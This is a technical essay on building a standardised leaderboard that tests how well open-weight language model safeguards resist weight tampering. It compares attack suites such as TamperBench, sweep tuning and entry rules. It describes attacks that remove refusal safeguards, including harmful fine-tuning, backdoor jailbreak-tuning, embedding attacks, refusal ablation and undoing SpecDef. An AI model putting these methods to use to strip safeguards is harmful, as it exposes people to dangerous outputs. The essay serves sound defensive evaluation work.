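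Maintenance includes correcting the benchmark's mistakes. In May 2022 the maintainers found that their code had been resizing and cropping some test images unnecessarily. Fixing this swapped the top two entries in one table. Because the evaluation was central and public, one correction could fix the whole table.

### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

In image classification, researchers choose the limit ε so that a picture's correct class stays the same anywhere within it, which means a classifier whose output changes there has made a mistake. Weights have no natural limit, because an attacker has no reason to care how far they have moved as long as the model still works. A leaderboard for open-weight models would need an attack budget and a utility constraint, meaning how much general ability the tampered model must keep. Both choices are partly arbitrary, but RobustBench also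 relies on conventional values of ε and has separate tables for different limits. Separate tables for a few attack budgets would be a reasonable equivalent.

Image attacks also take much less computation than weight attacks. The appendix to *RobustBench* gives running times of 1.6 to 15.1 hours for a full evaluation on a single graphics processor. One CIFAR-10 classifier took 11.8 hours for 10,000 pictures, or about four seconds per picture. A weight attack requires an entire training run and a test of the tampered model to produce one result. The search by Hossain and colleagues needed 40 such runs for most attacks on each model.

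The results of the small image attacks also vary less between runs, because chance largely averages out over thousands of pictures. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four classifiers, the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points. Repeated runs of a single attack on TAR, by contrast, gave widely different results. The weight attacks that most need repeating also take the most compute.

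AutoAttack needs no tuning, and this may be its hardest property to copy. APGD can adjust its steps because it can measure how close it is to success from the classifier's scores at every step, and checking for success only requires comparing two class labels. A fine-tuning attack can also follow an error, but that error measures how well the model fits the attacker's training examples. To find out how harmful the model has become, evaluators have to generate answers and grade them, and graders disagree. Evaluators therefore use automated searches, or sweeps, whose results depend on how long they run.

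"Worst case" also means something different for weight attacks. An attacker can use a different attack on each image, so AutoAttack takes the worst result for each image. A weight attack produces one altered model that answers all the questions, and gains on some questions may come with losses on others, so it is more natural to compare whole runs.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. In 2021, the Model Zoo took up about 24 gigabytes and cost two dollars a month to host. A single model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, but hosting a hundred defended checkpoints would still be affordable. RobustBench paid nothing extra for computing because its maintainers used their research groups' machines, and a leaderboard for open-weight models could hardly rely on that.

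Several features of RobustBench carry over with little change:

- **Central testing.** Maintainers run one versioned attack suite on the exact checkpoint that the developers submit.
- **Different kinds of attack, scored by the worst result.** Each of AutoAttack's four attacks does much worse than the best of the others on at least one classifier, and there is no reason to expect a single weight attack to be more dependable.
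- **A second score for the best known attack.** This gives adaptive attacks a place without forcing the maintainers to invent one for every entry.
- **A warning flag.** The principle is that a weaker attack should not beat a stronger one, although the comparison that triggers the flag would have to be different for weights.
- **Entry rules and a stated threat model for each table.** The particular rules about image gradients do not transfer.
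- **Downloadable entries.** Outsiders can then test new attacks on many defences at once.

*VanillaBench* points out that RobustBench lacks ordinary classifiers for comparison, and most of its tables have at most one undefended entry, so a reader can't easily tell how much accuracy a defence gave up. A leaderboard for open-weight models could avoid this gap by requiring developers to submit the undefended model alongside the defended checkpoint and running the same attacks on both.

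## Which attacks a standard suite should contain

The nine attacks in TamperBench are the nearest equivalent to AutoAttack for open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues released the benchmark in February 2026 and presented a revised version later that year at KDD, a data-mining conference. Nine attacks may be more than a leaderboard needs, since most require a long search over settings for every model. They may also be too similar to reveal when a defence works against one kind of attack but fails against others.

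### The nine attacks in TamperBench

Eight of the nine fine-tune the model, and the ninth leaves its weights alone.

- Harmful fine-tuning, in a full and a low-rank (LoRA) version, trains the model on harmful requests with compliant answers. This is the most direct attack, and it shows whether a defence achieves anything against someone who makes no effort to be clever.
- Benign fine-tuning, also full and low-rank, trains the model on harmless text. It measures how much of the safeguard a well-meaning developer would destroy by accident.
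- Multilingual fine-tuning uses harmful examples in a language other than English. Earlier research had found that harmful training in one language weakens refusals in all of them, so this attack tests whether a safeguard depends on the language of the tampering.
- Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. The training examples contain a jailbreak prompt, and the model learns to give in to it. TamperBench has three kinds. The backdoor version ties compliance to a fixed trigger phrase, the style-modulation version ties it to a way of framing the request, and the competing-objectives version sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse.
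- The embedding attack works while the model is running. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a model converts each word fragment before processing it, and the attack searches for embeddings that lead to a harmful answer. If it succeeds, the harmful behaviour was still within reach and no retraining was necessary.

The suite includes the last attack because attackers can access more of an open-weight model than its prompts and answers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests that vary only the input can't fully evaluate the risks of such a model. TamperBench takes its definition of tampering from this paper.

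Researchers first developed jailbreak-tuning to get past the moderation of commercial fine-tuning services, where an attacker has to hide a little harmful data among a lot of harmless data. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no such moderation, so in the KDD version Hossain and colleagues train on harmful data only. That is a sensible worst case, but it makes the attacks more alike. Ordinary low-rank harmful fine-tuning and all three kinds of jailbreak-tuning train the same sort of adapter on examples from the same collection, and differ mainly in the wording around each example.

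### How the attacks compared on 21 models

For each attack, Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. They report these mean StrongREJECT scores for the six attacks that train on harmful data.

| Attack | Mean score after the attack |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, full | 0.82 |
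| Harmful fine-tuning, low-rank | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

The competing-objectives attack produced the worst-case score for 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven. On average, the attack beat plain full fine-tuning by only 0.02, a gap that could easily be chance.

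The choice among the leading attacks hardly matters for undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's average score across the malicious attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85, and its worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Any competent fine-tuning attack removes an ordinary refusal safeguard, so evaluators can't use these models to determine which attacks a suite needs.

The embedding attack raised harmfulness only mildly on models of this size, which may partly reflect less tuning. One run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so Hossain and colleagues didn't search over its settings and used a configuration that had worked well in earlier research. The other eight attacks got 40 attempts per model.

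Benign fine-tuning also did damage, though less than the malicious attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two benign attacks averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious ones, with little loss of general ability.

### A diverse suite and a long one

A suite can contain several attacks without being diverse. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) has four attacks, all full fine-tuning with the same settings. They differ only in their training text. Three use different kinds of biological material, and the fourth begins with harmless text and switches partway through. Across 11 models, the ranking barely changed from one attack to the next. Dahlgren and Muhamed take this as a sign that their score reflects the model and not the choice of attack. It also suggests that three of the four attacks added little to the ranking. Because the suite has no low-rank attack, it could not have exposed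 the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues found in TAR when they switched one attack from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

Variants of a single attack can be redundant too. Hossain and colleagues let the search for one low-rank attack choose among three optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates), and it found no stronger attack than it had with the standard optimiser alone.

If a leaderboard ranks defences by their worst result, an attack earns its place by being the worst for at least one entry. Let s(a, m) be the hazard score of model m after attack a. The worst-case score of m under a suite S is

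W(m, S) = max s(a, m) over all attacks a in S,

and the value of an attack is the most that any model's worst-case score would fall without it:

V(a) = max [ W(m, S) − W(m, S without a) ] over all models m.

Removing a zero-value attack from the suite doesn't change any worst-case score. The table applies this to invented scores for three hypothetical defences. Higher scores mean more harm.

| Attack | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C | Mean | Value of the attack |
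|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Embedding attack | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Worst case | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | | |

Full fine-tuning does well against A and B but is never the strongest attack on any defence, so the maintainers could drop it. The embedding attack has by far the lowest mean, yet removing it would lower defence C's score from 0.79 to 0.44 and move C from second place to first. Maintainers therefore can't decide which attacks to keep from average scores like those for TamperBench, because an attack that fails against most models may be the only one that works against a particular defence.

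An attack can seem to add little when the suite also contains a similar one. Dropping low-rank fine-tuning lowers A's score by 0.01 and dropping jailbreak-tuning doesn't lower it at all, but dropping both lowers it by 0.06. Maintainers should therefore remove one attack at a time and recalculate after each removal. They should also ignore values smaller than the differences between repeated runs. By that standard, low-rank fine-tuning's value of 0.01 is probably too small to justify including it in the table.

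The answer also depends on the models. Only 5 of the 21 in the main comparison had a tamper-resistance defence, and a calculation dominated by undefended models would make most attacks look redundant. Hossain and colleagues also made 21 defended models, by applying seven defences to each of three models, and ran the suite on them. Those models would be a better basis, but all seven defences protect refusals. An attack that is redundant for them might still be the most damaging one for a model trained to lack hazardous knowledge.

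Benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless text, will rarely be the worst attack, but it is worth including because it can show differences between defences that malicious attacks don't. CRL, for example, did no better than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct against malicious attacks, but after benign fine-tuning it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. A developer who worries mainly about accidents by honest users would want to know that. A leaderboard could give benign attacks their own column and leave them out of the worst-case score.

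Redundant attacks take up a lot of computing time. Eight attacks with 40 runs each come to 320 fine-tuning runs per model, and the single embedding run takes as much computing time as seven or eight more. Searching over the embedding attack's settings with 40 runs as well would take as much as 280 to 320 fine-tuning runs, almost as much as the other eight attacks together. Dropping two redundant kinds of jailbreak-tuning would free enough computing time for about ten embedding runs, and evaluators would probably learn more from those.

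### What the existing toolkits leave out

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* has fewer kinds of attack than TamperBench, but it includes refusal ablation, which is not among TamperBench's nine. This attack finds the direction in a model's activations most closely associated with refusing and removes it from the weights, without any training. The table compares the attacks in the three frameworks.

| | TamperBench | Safety Gap Toolkit | TamperTest |
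|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on harmful or hazardous material | yes | yes | yes |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on such material | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | yes | yes | only as the first part of one attack |
| Fine-tuning in another language | yes | no | no |
| Jailbreak-tuning | three kinds | no | no |
| Embedding attack | yes | no | no |
| Refusal ablation | not among the nine | yes | no |
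| Main target of the attacks | refusals | refusals | missing biological knowledge |

There is a good case for including refusal ablation in a standard suite. In the Safety Gap Toolkit experiments, a grader usually rated fine-tuned Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original model's. Models with refusal ablation answered about as well as before, so the attack should rarely violate a utility constraint. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also reports that attacks without training, including refusal ablation, caused large increases in harmful answers despite safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning.

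Leaving out refusal ablation can also be unfair to a defence. One of the five defended models in the main TamperBench comparison uses ReFAT, which simulates refusal ablation during training. The comparison's nine attacks don't include refusal ablation, so ReFAT gets no credit if it resists that attack. CRL is in a similar position, because it was designed to resist attacks on prompts and embeddings, and only one of the nine is of that type.

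TamperTest's attacks are meant to restore knowledge that a developer has removed, whereas Hossain and colleagues study only defences that protect a model's refusals. A leaderboard that admits models with filtered pretraining data would therefore need a second set of fine-tuning attacks, like those in TamperTest, and probably a separate table.

Casper and colleagues find that no framework comes close to covering the full range of tampering. They list several methods that can weaken a model's safety but that researchers have not yet tried as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models: pruning, low-rank modifications, attacks on internal representations, merging, quantization, distillation and backdoor insertion. TamperBench's embedding attack and its backdoor version of jailbreak-tuning partly cover two of these. The following four attacks are missing from all three frameworks.

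- Pruning deletes some of a model's weights, usually to make it smaller or faster. It could remove the weights that a safeguard depends on.
- Quantization stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A defence that relies on finely adjusted weights might not survive the rounding.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models. If only one of them has the safeguard, the result may have a weaker version of it.
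- Distillation trains a second model to imitate the first. The defended weights never change, so a leaderboard would have to decide whether this counts as tampering at all.

People do all of these for ordinary reasons, so including them would also measure accidental damage. The first three need little or no training in their simplest forms, so they would add little to the compute needed for 320 fine-tuning runs. It is unknown whether any of them would be the worst attack for some defence. To find out, the maintainers could run them once on the public defended checkpoints, then keep the ones that change a worst-case score.

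### A first version of the suite

For refusal safeguards, the evidence supports a suite with fewer kinds of fine-tuning than TamperBench and more of the other kinds of attack. It could reasonably start with full and low-rank harmful fine-tuning, competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, the embedding attack and refusal ablation. Benign fine-tuning and quantization would go in a separate column, because they can remove safeguards by accident. Full fine-tuning stays despite the invented example, because real defences may respond differently to full and low-rank attacks, as TAR did. The backdoor, style-modulation and multilingual fine-tuning attacks would each be added only if found to be the most damaging attack on some defended model. Multilingual fine-tuning is the most likely of these to qualify, since a defence trained only on English text might resist every other attack and fail against that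 one.

TamperBench would be a practical place to build such a suite. An outside researcher can add an attack as a single component that works with the existing search and scoring programs. Hossain and colleagues refer readers to their code repository for the current list of attacks. The team hopes that others will refine and improve the tool, according to the University of Waterloo news item *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The KDD paper offers a toolkit and a one-time comparison, but not a maintained ranking.

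A suite that anyone can extend needs version numbers. Two people could both cite TamperBench and disagree about whether the defence CRL works, because CRL's results changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, the three jailbreak-tuning attacks used harmless data with 2% harmful data mixed in, and Hossain and colleagues named CRL, then called Triplet, as the leading defence. In the KDD version, those attacks use only harmful data, and CRL does no better on average than the undefended model under malicious attacks. The change of data may not fully explain the difference, because the test of general ability also grew from 140 questions to 560.

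## How hard each attack should be tuned

Each version of an attack suite also has to specify how hard the maintainers tune each attack. AutoAttack needs no tuning, but weight attacks have settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, that evaluators have to choose with an automated sweep.

### Why weight attacks still have settings

The main attack in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack derives its initial step size from ε, the limit on changes to the image, so the user chooses only the number of steps. A fine-tuning attack has no such limit from which to derive an initial learning rate.

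The best learning rate also differs between models, and a defence can change it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a defence that goes beyond filtering by repeatedly making the model worse, during pretraining, at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and measured how much medical text an attacker needs to bring the model to the level of an unfiltered one. In one set of models, the fastest attack on the defended model used twice the learning rate of the fastest attack on a model with filtering alone. An evaluator who tuned the attack on the filtered model and reused the settings on the defended model would have overestimated the benefit of the defence.

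Glarou and Jaggi therefore repeated the search for every model and every random seed. They also checked that the next lower and next higher rates both did worse. This check takes little compute, and it is useful because a stronger attack may lie just outside the range if the best value is at its edge.

Careful tuning of attacks is not yet standard. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning, gives a single learning rate for its resistance tests.

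### How TamperBench searches

TamperBench runs 40 trials of each of its eight fine-tuning attacks on each model. In each trial, the search program picks a combination of settings, fine-tunes a copy of the model, and measures its harmfulness and general ability. Hossain and colleagues then report the most harmful trial that stayed within the 10% limit on lost ability.

The program varies the learning rate, its schedule, the number of steps, the text format and, for low-rank attacks, the size of the adapter. Every setting except the learning rate comes from a short list, and the lists for a low-rank attack allow 144 combinations. Forty trials can't cover them all, so it matters how the program selects which ones to try.

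TamperBench uses Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose each new combination of settings. After each trial, the program updates a statistical estimate of how well each untried combination would do, and of how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks a combination either because similar ones did well or because few trials have covered that part of the range. If very low learning rates keep failing, for example, most later trials will use higher ones. Random search, the usual alternative, draws each combination independently of earlier results.

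Bayesian search may find good settings sooner, but *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) notes that it is generally less reproducible and harder to run in parallel.

TamperBench searches for the attack settings with the highest StrongREJECT scores and applies its limit on lost ability only afterwards. It may therefore waste trials on settings that wreck the model. In the most harmful full fine-tuning trial on Qwen3-8B, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so the trial didn't count. Penalising lost ability during the search would probably make more of the 40 trials usable.

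A fair comparison may also require tuning the defences. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a small sweep over each competing defence's settings, with an AI model proposing further settings as a fairness check. When Hossain and colleagues tuned defences, they first found the strongest version of a weakened attack on the undefended model, then tuned the defence against it. They then searched for new attack settings on the defended model. Without this second search, they would have tested the defence only against the settings it was tuned to resist.

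### The best of many runs

Suppose every run of an attack has the same chance p of removing a safeguard, independently of the other runs. The chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per run | At least one success in 5 runs | At least one success in 40 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 149 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.985 | 29 |
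| 0.30 | 0.83 | above 0.999 | 9 |

If p is 0.1, a team that runs the attack five times will probably report that the defence held, while one that runs it 40 times will almost certainly report that it failed. A score therefore means little without the number of trials. For any p above zero, the formula approaches 1 as n grows, which fits the view of Casper and colleagues that a defence can only make tampering more onerous. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.02 would be a real improvement, since the attacker would need about five times as many runs. But a leaderboard that recorded only whether any of 40 runs succeeded would often show no difference.

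The same reasoning applies to harm scores, which are a matter of degree. If F(y) is the probability that one run scores at most y, the best of n runs scores at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ. Dodge and colleagues use this formula to estimate, from only the trials already run, how the expected best score rises with the number of trials. In one of their comparisons, a simple text classifier outperformed a neural network for budgets of up to about 10 trials but did worse for larger ones.

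The ranking of two defences could also reverse as the number of trials grows. One defence might make nearly every attack run fail but leave a few settings where the attack works very well, while another makes every run slightly less harmful. The first would probably look better after five trials and worse after 40.

The formula Dodge and colleagues use to estimate these curves is biased downward. If five trials score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it puts the expected best of five at 0.72, although the best score was 0.8. It assumes samples are drawn from these runs with replacement, so some samples leave out the best run. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticises this bias, which in an attack sweep would make the defence look stronger than it is.

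Small samples are a bigger problem. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials and found that whether one ever overtook the other depended on the sample. They recommend publishing a confidence band around each curve and provide a method for calculating it.

These methods assume independent trials, as in random search. Hossain and colleagues used Bayesian search, in which each choice of settings depends on earlier results, though they call their 40 trials independent. Leaderboard maintainers who want to publish such curves would need to use random search, or at least begin each sweep with a batch of random trials.

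### When the best result is partly luck

Taking the best of 40 trials also favours trials whose scores are too high by chance. If all 40 produce models with a true harmfulness score of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measurement will be about 0.74 on average. If the leaderboard then takes the highest score from eight such attacks, it is choosing among 320 measurements, and that average rises to about 0.76, even though every model's true score is 0.70.

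This is selection noise. Hossain and colleagues use the same StrongREJECT questions to choose the best trial and to score it, and they describe no separate test set. The bias is probably smaller than in the example, because all the trials use the same questions and so share some of the error.

A separate test set fixes the problem. The search program uses only a selection set of questions to choose a winner, and evaluators then score that model on new questions. In the example, the winner's true score is still 0.70, and its score on the new questions is as likely to be too low as too high, so the published score will be right on average. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) gives this as one of two ways to get an unbiased estimate. The other is nested resampling, which repeats the split in several ways and combines the results. Either should take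 little compute compared with 40 training runs.

Evaluators should also re-test general ability, because some trials will pass by luck. With 560 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the 10% limit allows a drop of only 4.5 points.

Repeated attacks on TAR and RepNoise gave very different results with different training seeds. When a lucky seed produces an unusually harmful model, the harmfulness is real and the attacker can keep the model. Evaluators should therefore re-test the saved weights of the winning trial instead of training a new model with the same settings.

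A noisy search can also choose the wrong trial. Schneider and colleagues call it overtuning when a search chooses a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already tried. They re-analysed large collections of searches from ordinary machine learning, leaving out those with almost no improvement to lose. About 60% showed no overtuning, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. In an attack sweep, overtuning would mean choosing a weaker attack than one already found, which would make the defence look stronger. Selection noise can therefore cause a sweep to overstate the harm of the model it chooses and still miss a more harmful one.

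### What the sweep holds fixed

Hossain and colleagues' main sweep doesn't vary the optimiser or the amount of harmful data. They checked these two choices with 70 trials for each variant of a low-rank attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found no stronger attack with other optimisers, but this is only weak evidence that the optimiser doesn't matter, because the same number of trials had to cover more combinations.

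Increasing the data from 64 to 3,000 examples raised the best StrongREJECT score from about 0.63 to about 0.70, with a similar loss of general ability. The main comparison uses 1,350 examples, so it may understate what an attacker with more data could achieve.

Using AdamW for every attack could become a problem as developers change the optimisers they pretrain with. Most open models were pretrained with Adam or a close relative such as AdamW, but the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used a newer optimiser, Muon. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, pretrained one model with Adam and another with Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimisers. Switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning gave worse results, even after a search over learning rates, and lowered the best learning rate. The gap was smaller with low-rank adapters. Glarou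 and Jaggi likewise found that attacks with AdamW were slower against their Muon-pretrained models.

Evidence on the choice of fine-tuning optimiser is mixed. In experiments with 60-million-parameter models, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the choice made little difference to Muon-pretrained models. Still, if a sweep uses only AdamW, a Muon-pretrained model could look tamper-resistant because the attack suits it badly. Adding Muon to the sweep for those models would be a sensible precaution.

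### Equal trials, equal compute or equal money

A leaderboard also needs a rule for what counts as attacking two models equally hard. The simplest is to give every model the same number of trials, but the attacker then spends far more on a large model than on a small one. Compared with rules based on cost, equal trials favour small models, because large ones get no credit for being more expensive to attack.

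Equal compute instead makes larger models look safer. The compute needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the compute for 40 runs on an 8-billion-parameter model is enough for only four full runs on a 70-billion-parameter one. If each run has a 0.1 chance of success, the attacker succeeds against the small model with probability 0.985 and against the large one with probability 0.34. The large model would appear much safer even though its safeguard is no better. This comparison helps in assessing an attacker with a fixed amount of compute, but it could mislead someone choosing between defences. Lourie and colleagues nevertheless recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average cost of a trial when comparing models of different sizes.

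An equal budget in money comes closest to an attacker's own situation, but it favours models that need expensive hardware. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token, so under equal compute it would count roughly as a 32-billion-parameter model. Under equal money, the attacker must also pay for machines that can hold all its weights, about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If computing gets cheaper, a fixed sum also buys more trials, so new entries face a harder test than old ones.

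The same choice arises between attacks. TamperBench did no sweep for its embedding attack, which uses seven to eight times as much compute per run as fine-tuning. The attack would need 40 runs to match fine-tuning's number of trials, or about five to match its compute. Hossain and colleagues also reduced the number of trials from 40 to 30 for their 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, which falls between equal trials and equal compute.

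The three rules are nearly equivalent for a defended checkpoint and the undefended model it came from, because a run takes about the same compute and money on both. An equal number of trials would therefore work well within a table of similar-sized models. If the maintainers also published the compute and price of each trial, readers could work out how many trials a particular attacker's budget would cover.

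## Entry rules and signs of a false defence

A long sweep can still give a misleadingly good score if the defence disrupts the attacker's search without making the model safer. Researchers who test image classifiers call this gradient masking, and it is the main reason RobustBench restricts its entries.

### Gradient masking and its counterpart for weights

Suppose a developer takes an ordinary image classifier g and adds a step that rounds every brightness value to one of 64 levels, so that the new classifier is f(x) = g(round(x)). A very small change to x usually leaves the rounded picture unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient therefore fails, and the measured robust accuracy is high. But the adversarial pictures still exist, and an attacker can find many of them by attacking g and trying the results on f. The k-winners-take-all defence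 was a real case of misleading gradients.

Fine-tuning attacks also follow gradients, but they change the model's weights instead of the input image. The equivalent of gradient masking is therefore a defence that disrupts the attacker's training but leaves the harmful ability in the model.

TAR seems to work at least partly in this way. When Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's error and gradient size during attacks on version 2, they found that the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the error shot up instead of falling. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The learning-rate schedule that made their own attack so reliable also steadied the start of training and mostly removed the spike. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen TAR's training objective partly to avoid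 such an early spike in their simulated attacks, so a developer can miss this problem even when looking for it.

Qi and colleagues also suggest a way to tell whether knowledge is missing or only hidden. If a model regains an ability after training on unrelated material, the ability was probably still there. TAR regained most of its accuracy on hazardous biology after training on the "retain" set, the text it was meant to keep handling normally, but that set had once contained a lot of biology, which weakens the result. The evidence on RepNoise is clearer. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Earlier researchers had chosen those examples because they weaken safeguards, but none contained a harmful answer.

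### Whether SEAM is a case of masking

SEAM, which makes harmful training damage the model's general ability, is a harder case. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by what they try to do to the attacker. "Anchoring" defences, including TAR and RepNoise, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences, such as SEAM, let the attacker make progress but try to ruin the model along the way. The paper describes SEAM as making the harmful gradient damaging to follow rather than hiding it.

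On that description SEAM isn't gradient masking, because the damage is real. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that sets harmful and harmless gradients against each other, attacks no longer reduced general ability much. But SEAM shares the more important weakness that the harmful ability stays in the model, and the protection depends on the attacker taking a route that triggers the damage. Kuo and colleagues retrained SEAM on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and got harmful answers to between 73% and 96% of requests without fine-tuning.

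Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its average on general tests is above 30%. In one of their tests, which mixed harmful examples into harmless training data, SEAM passed by half a percentage point, with a harmfulness score of 9.5% and general ability of about 51%. SEAM still made a large difference, since the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 76.6%, but a leaderboard should publish the harmfulness and general ability scores, not just a pass.

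Other self-destruction defences may not damage the model enough. Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM but did test CTRAP, which trains a model to collapse after a simulated harmful step. In one attack on a defended Zephyr model, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss many attackers would accept.

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

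Could a defence simply make harmful training too slow to be worthwhile? Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, study this mathematically. (Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.) They start from a standard result about gradient descent, in which the number of steps needed grows in proportion to

(L · d / ε)²,

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, ε is how small the gradient has to become, and L is a limit on how sharply the error curves. High curvature forces the attacker to take small steps, because larger ones overshoot and training diverges. The defender can't do much about d, since a pretrained model is already close to most of the things an attacker might want to teach it. That leaves L.

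Their own defence, SpecDef, raises L directly. The largest singular values of a weight matrix determine how much it can stretch its input. SpecDef multiplies these values in a few matrices by a factor such as 10,000, then adds layers that undo the stretching, so the model's answers stay practically the same. At that factor, attempts to retrain hazardous biology into a Llama model diverged at all five learning rates tried. General ability barely changed, so SpecDef would probably rank near the top of a leaderboard that ran only ordinary fine-tuning attacks.

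Rosati and colleagues then prove that this protection is limited. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker who knows this can rewrite the model as a larger one that gives the same answers but trains normally. If M is the largest singular value in the defended model, a model about k times as large can bring it down to

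M^(1/k).

With M at one million, tripling the model's size can reduce M to 100. The defender has to multiply M each time to make the attacker add another fixed amount of size. In an experiment on a small model, undoing factors of 100,000, one million and ten million took models about 4, 6 and 10 times as large as the defended one. This would deter people with little skill or money, but not a well-funded group.

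The proof does not cover every defence that slows training. Rosati and colleagues examined TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods and found that the singular values were about the same as in the undefended model, so these defences must work in some other way. They seem to make the error unusually flat in the directions that matter to the attacker, and Rosati and colleagues found that this flatness was also easy to undo.

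They also ran ordinary fine-tuning attacks on nine earlier post-training defences. At the best learning rate for each defence, the model scored above 60% on hazardous biology within 20 to 66 steps, compared with 10 for an undefended Llama model. A model with filtered pretraining data took about 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported. But the attacks trained the models on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested them on 255 others, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns in the answers rather than biology. Rosati and colleagues raise the possibility that filtering obstructs the gradient, but this result is not enough to conclude that filtering merely hides knowledge.

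### What TAR does to ordinary use

A defence can also get a good hazard score by damaging the model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported a fall in general knowledge, but Qi and colleagues ran wider tests and found much worse losses elsewhere. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Undefended | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
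| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| BBH, reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

On GSM8K, version 2 lost almost all its ability, often because it wrote nonsense. MMLU alone showed a drop of about 11 points, which might have seemed acceptable. TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general (last row), perhaps because the new training overwrote some of its earlier refusal training.

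Qi and colleagues also wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and version 2 often gave garbled answers. The answers' perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict, was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for version 1 and 16.4 for version 2. The fix that stopped knowledge from reappearing when the prompt format changed also left version 2 unable to discuss ordinary biology properly.

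### Five rules for entries

Developers should have to release the weights of the defended checkpoint publicly. This goes further than RobustBench, which lets developers give the weights to the maintainers alone. In early 2026, Rosati and colleagues left SEAM, CTRAP and another defence out of their comparison partly because no public models were available. Kuo and colleagues had to retrain SEAM themselves, so they may not have attacked the same defence. Publication can have risks, and Zloczower and colleagues chose to release neither their defended nor their attacked models. Withholding attacked models makes sense, but withholding a defended version of a model that anyone can already download protects very little.

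Each entry also needs a threat model that states what the attacker may do, with what budget, and what counts as failure. SpecDef could be quite useful against accidental damage by honest users but is a poor defence against an informed attacker, so a single rank would be wrong for one of these purposes. Developers shouldn't write the threat model themselves, because they could exclude any attack that breaks their defence. The maintainers could instead offer a few standard threat models for developers to choose from.

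A defended model should have to show a minimum of general ability before it is attacked. It would be reasonable to apply the 10% limit on lost ability that TamperBench sets for attacks to defences too. A defended model would then have to keep at least 90% of the undefended model's score on each of several tests, not just on average. TAR version 2 would fail, since it keeps 84% of the MMLU score and 6% of the GSM8K score. SEAM would probably pass, since its average on general tests was 50.8%, against 51.6% for the undefended model.

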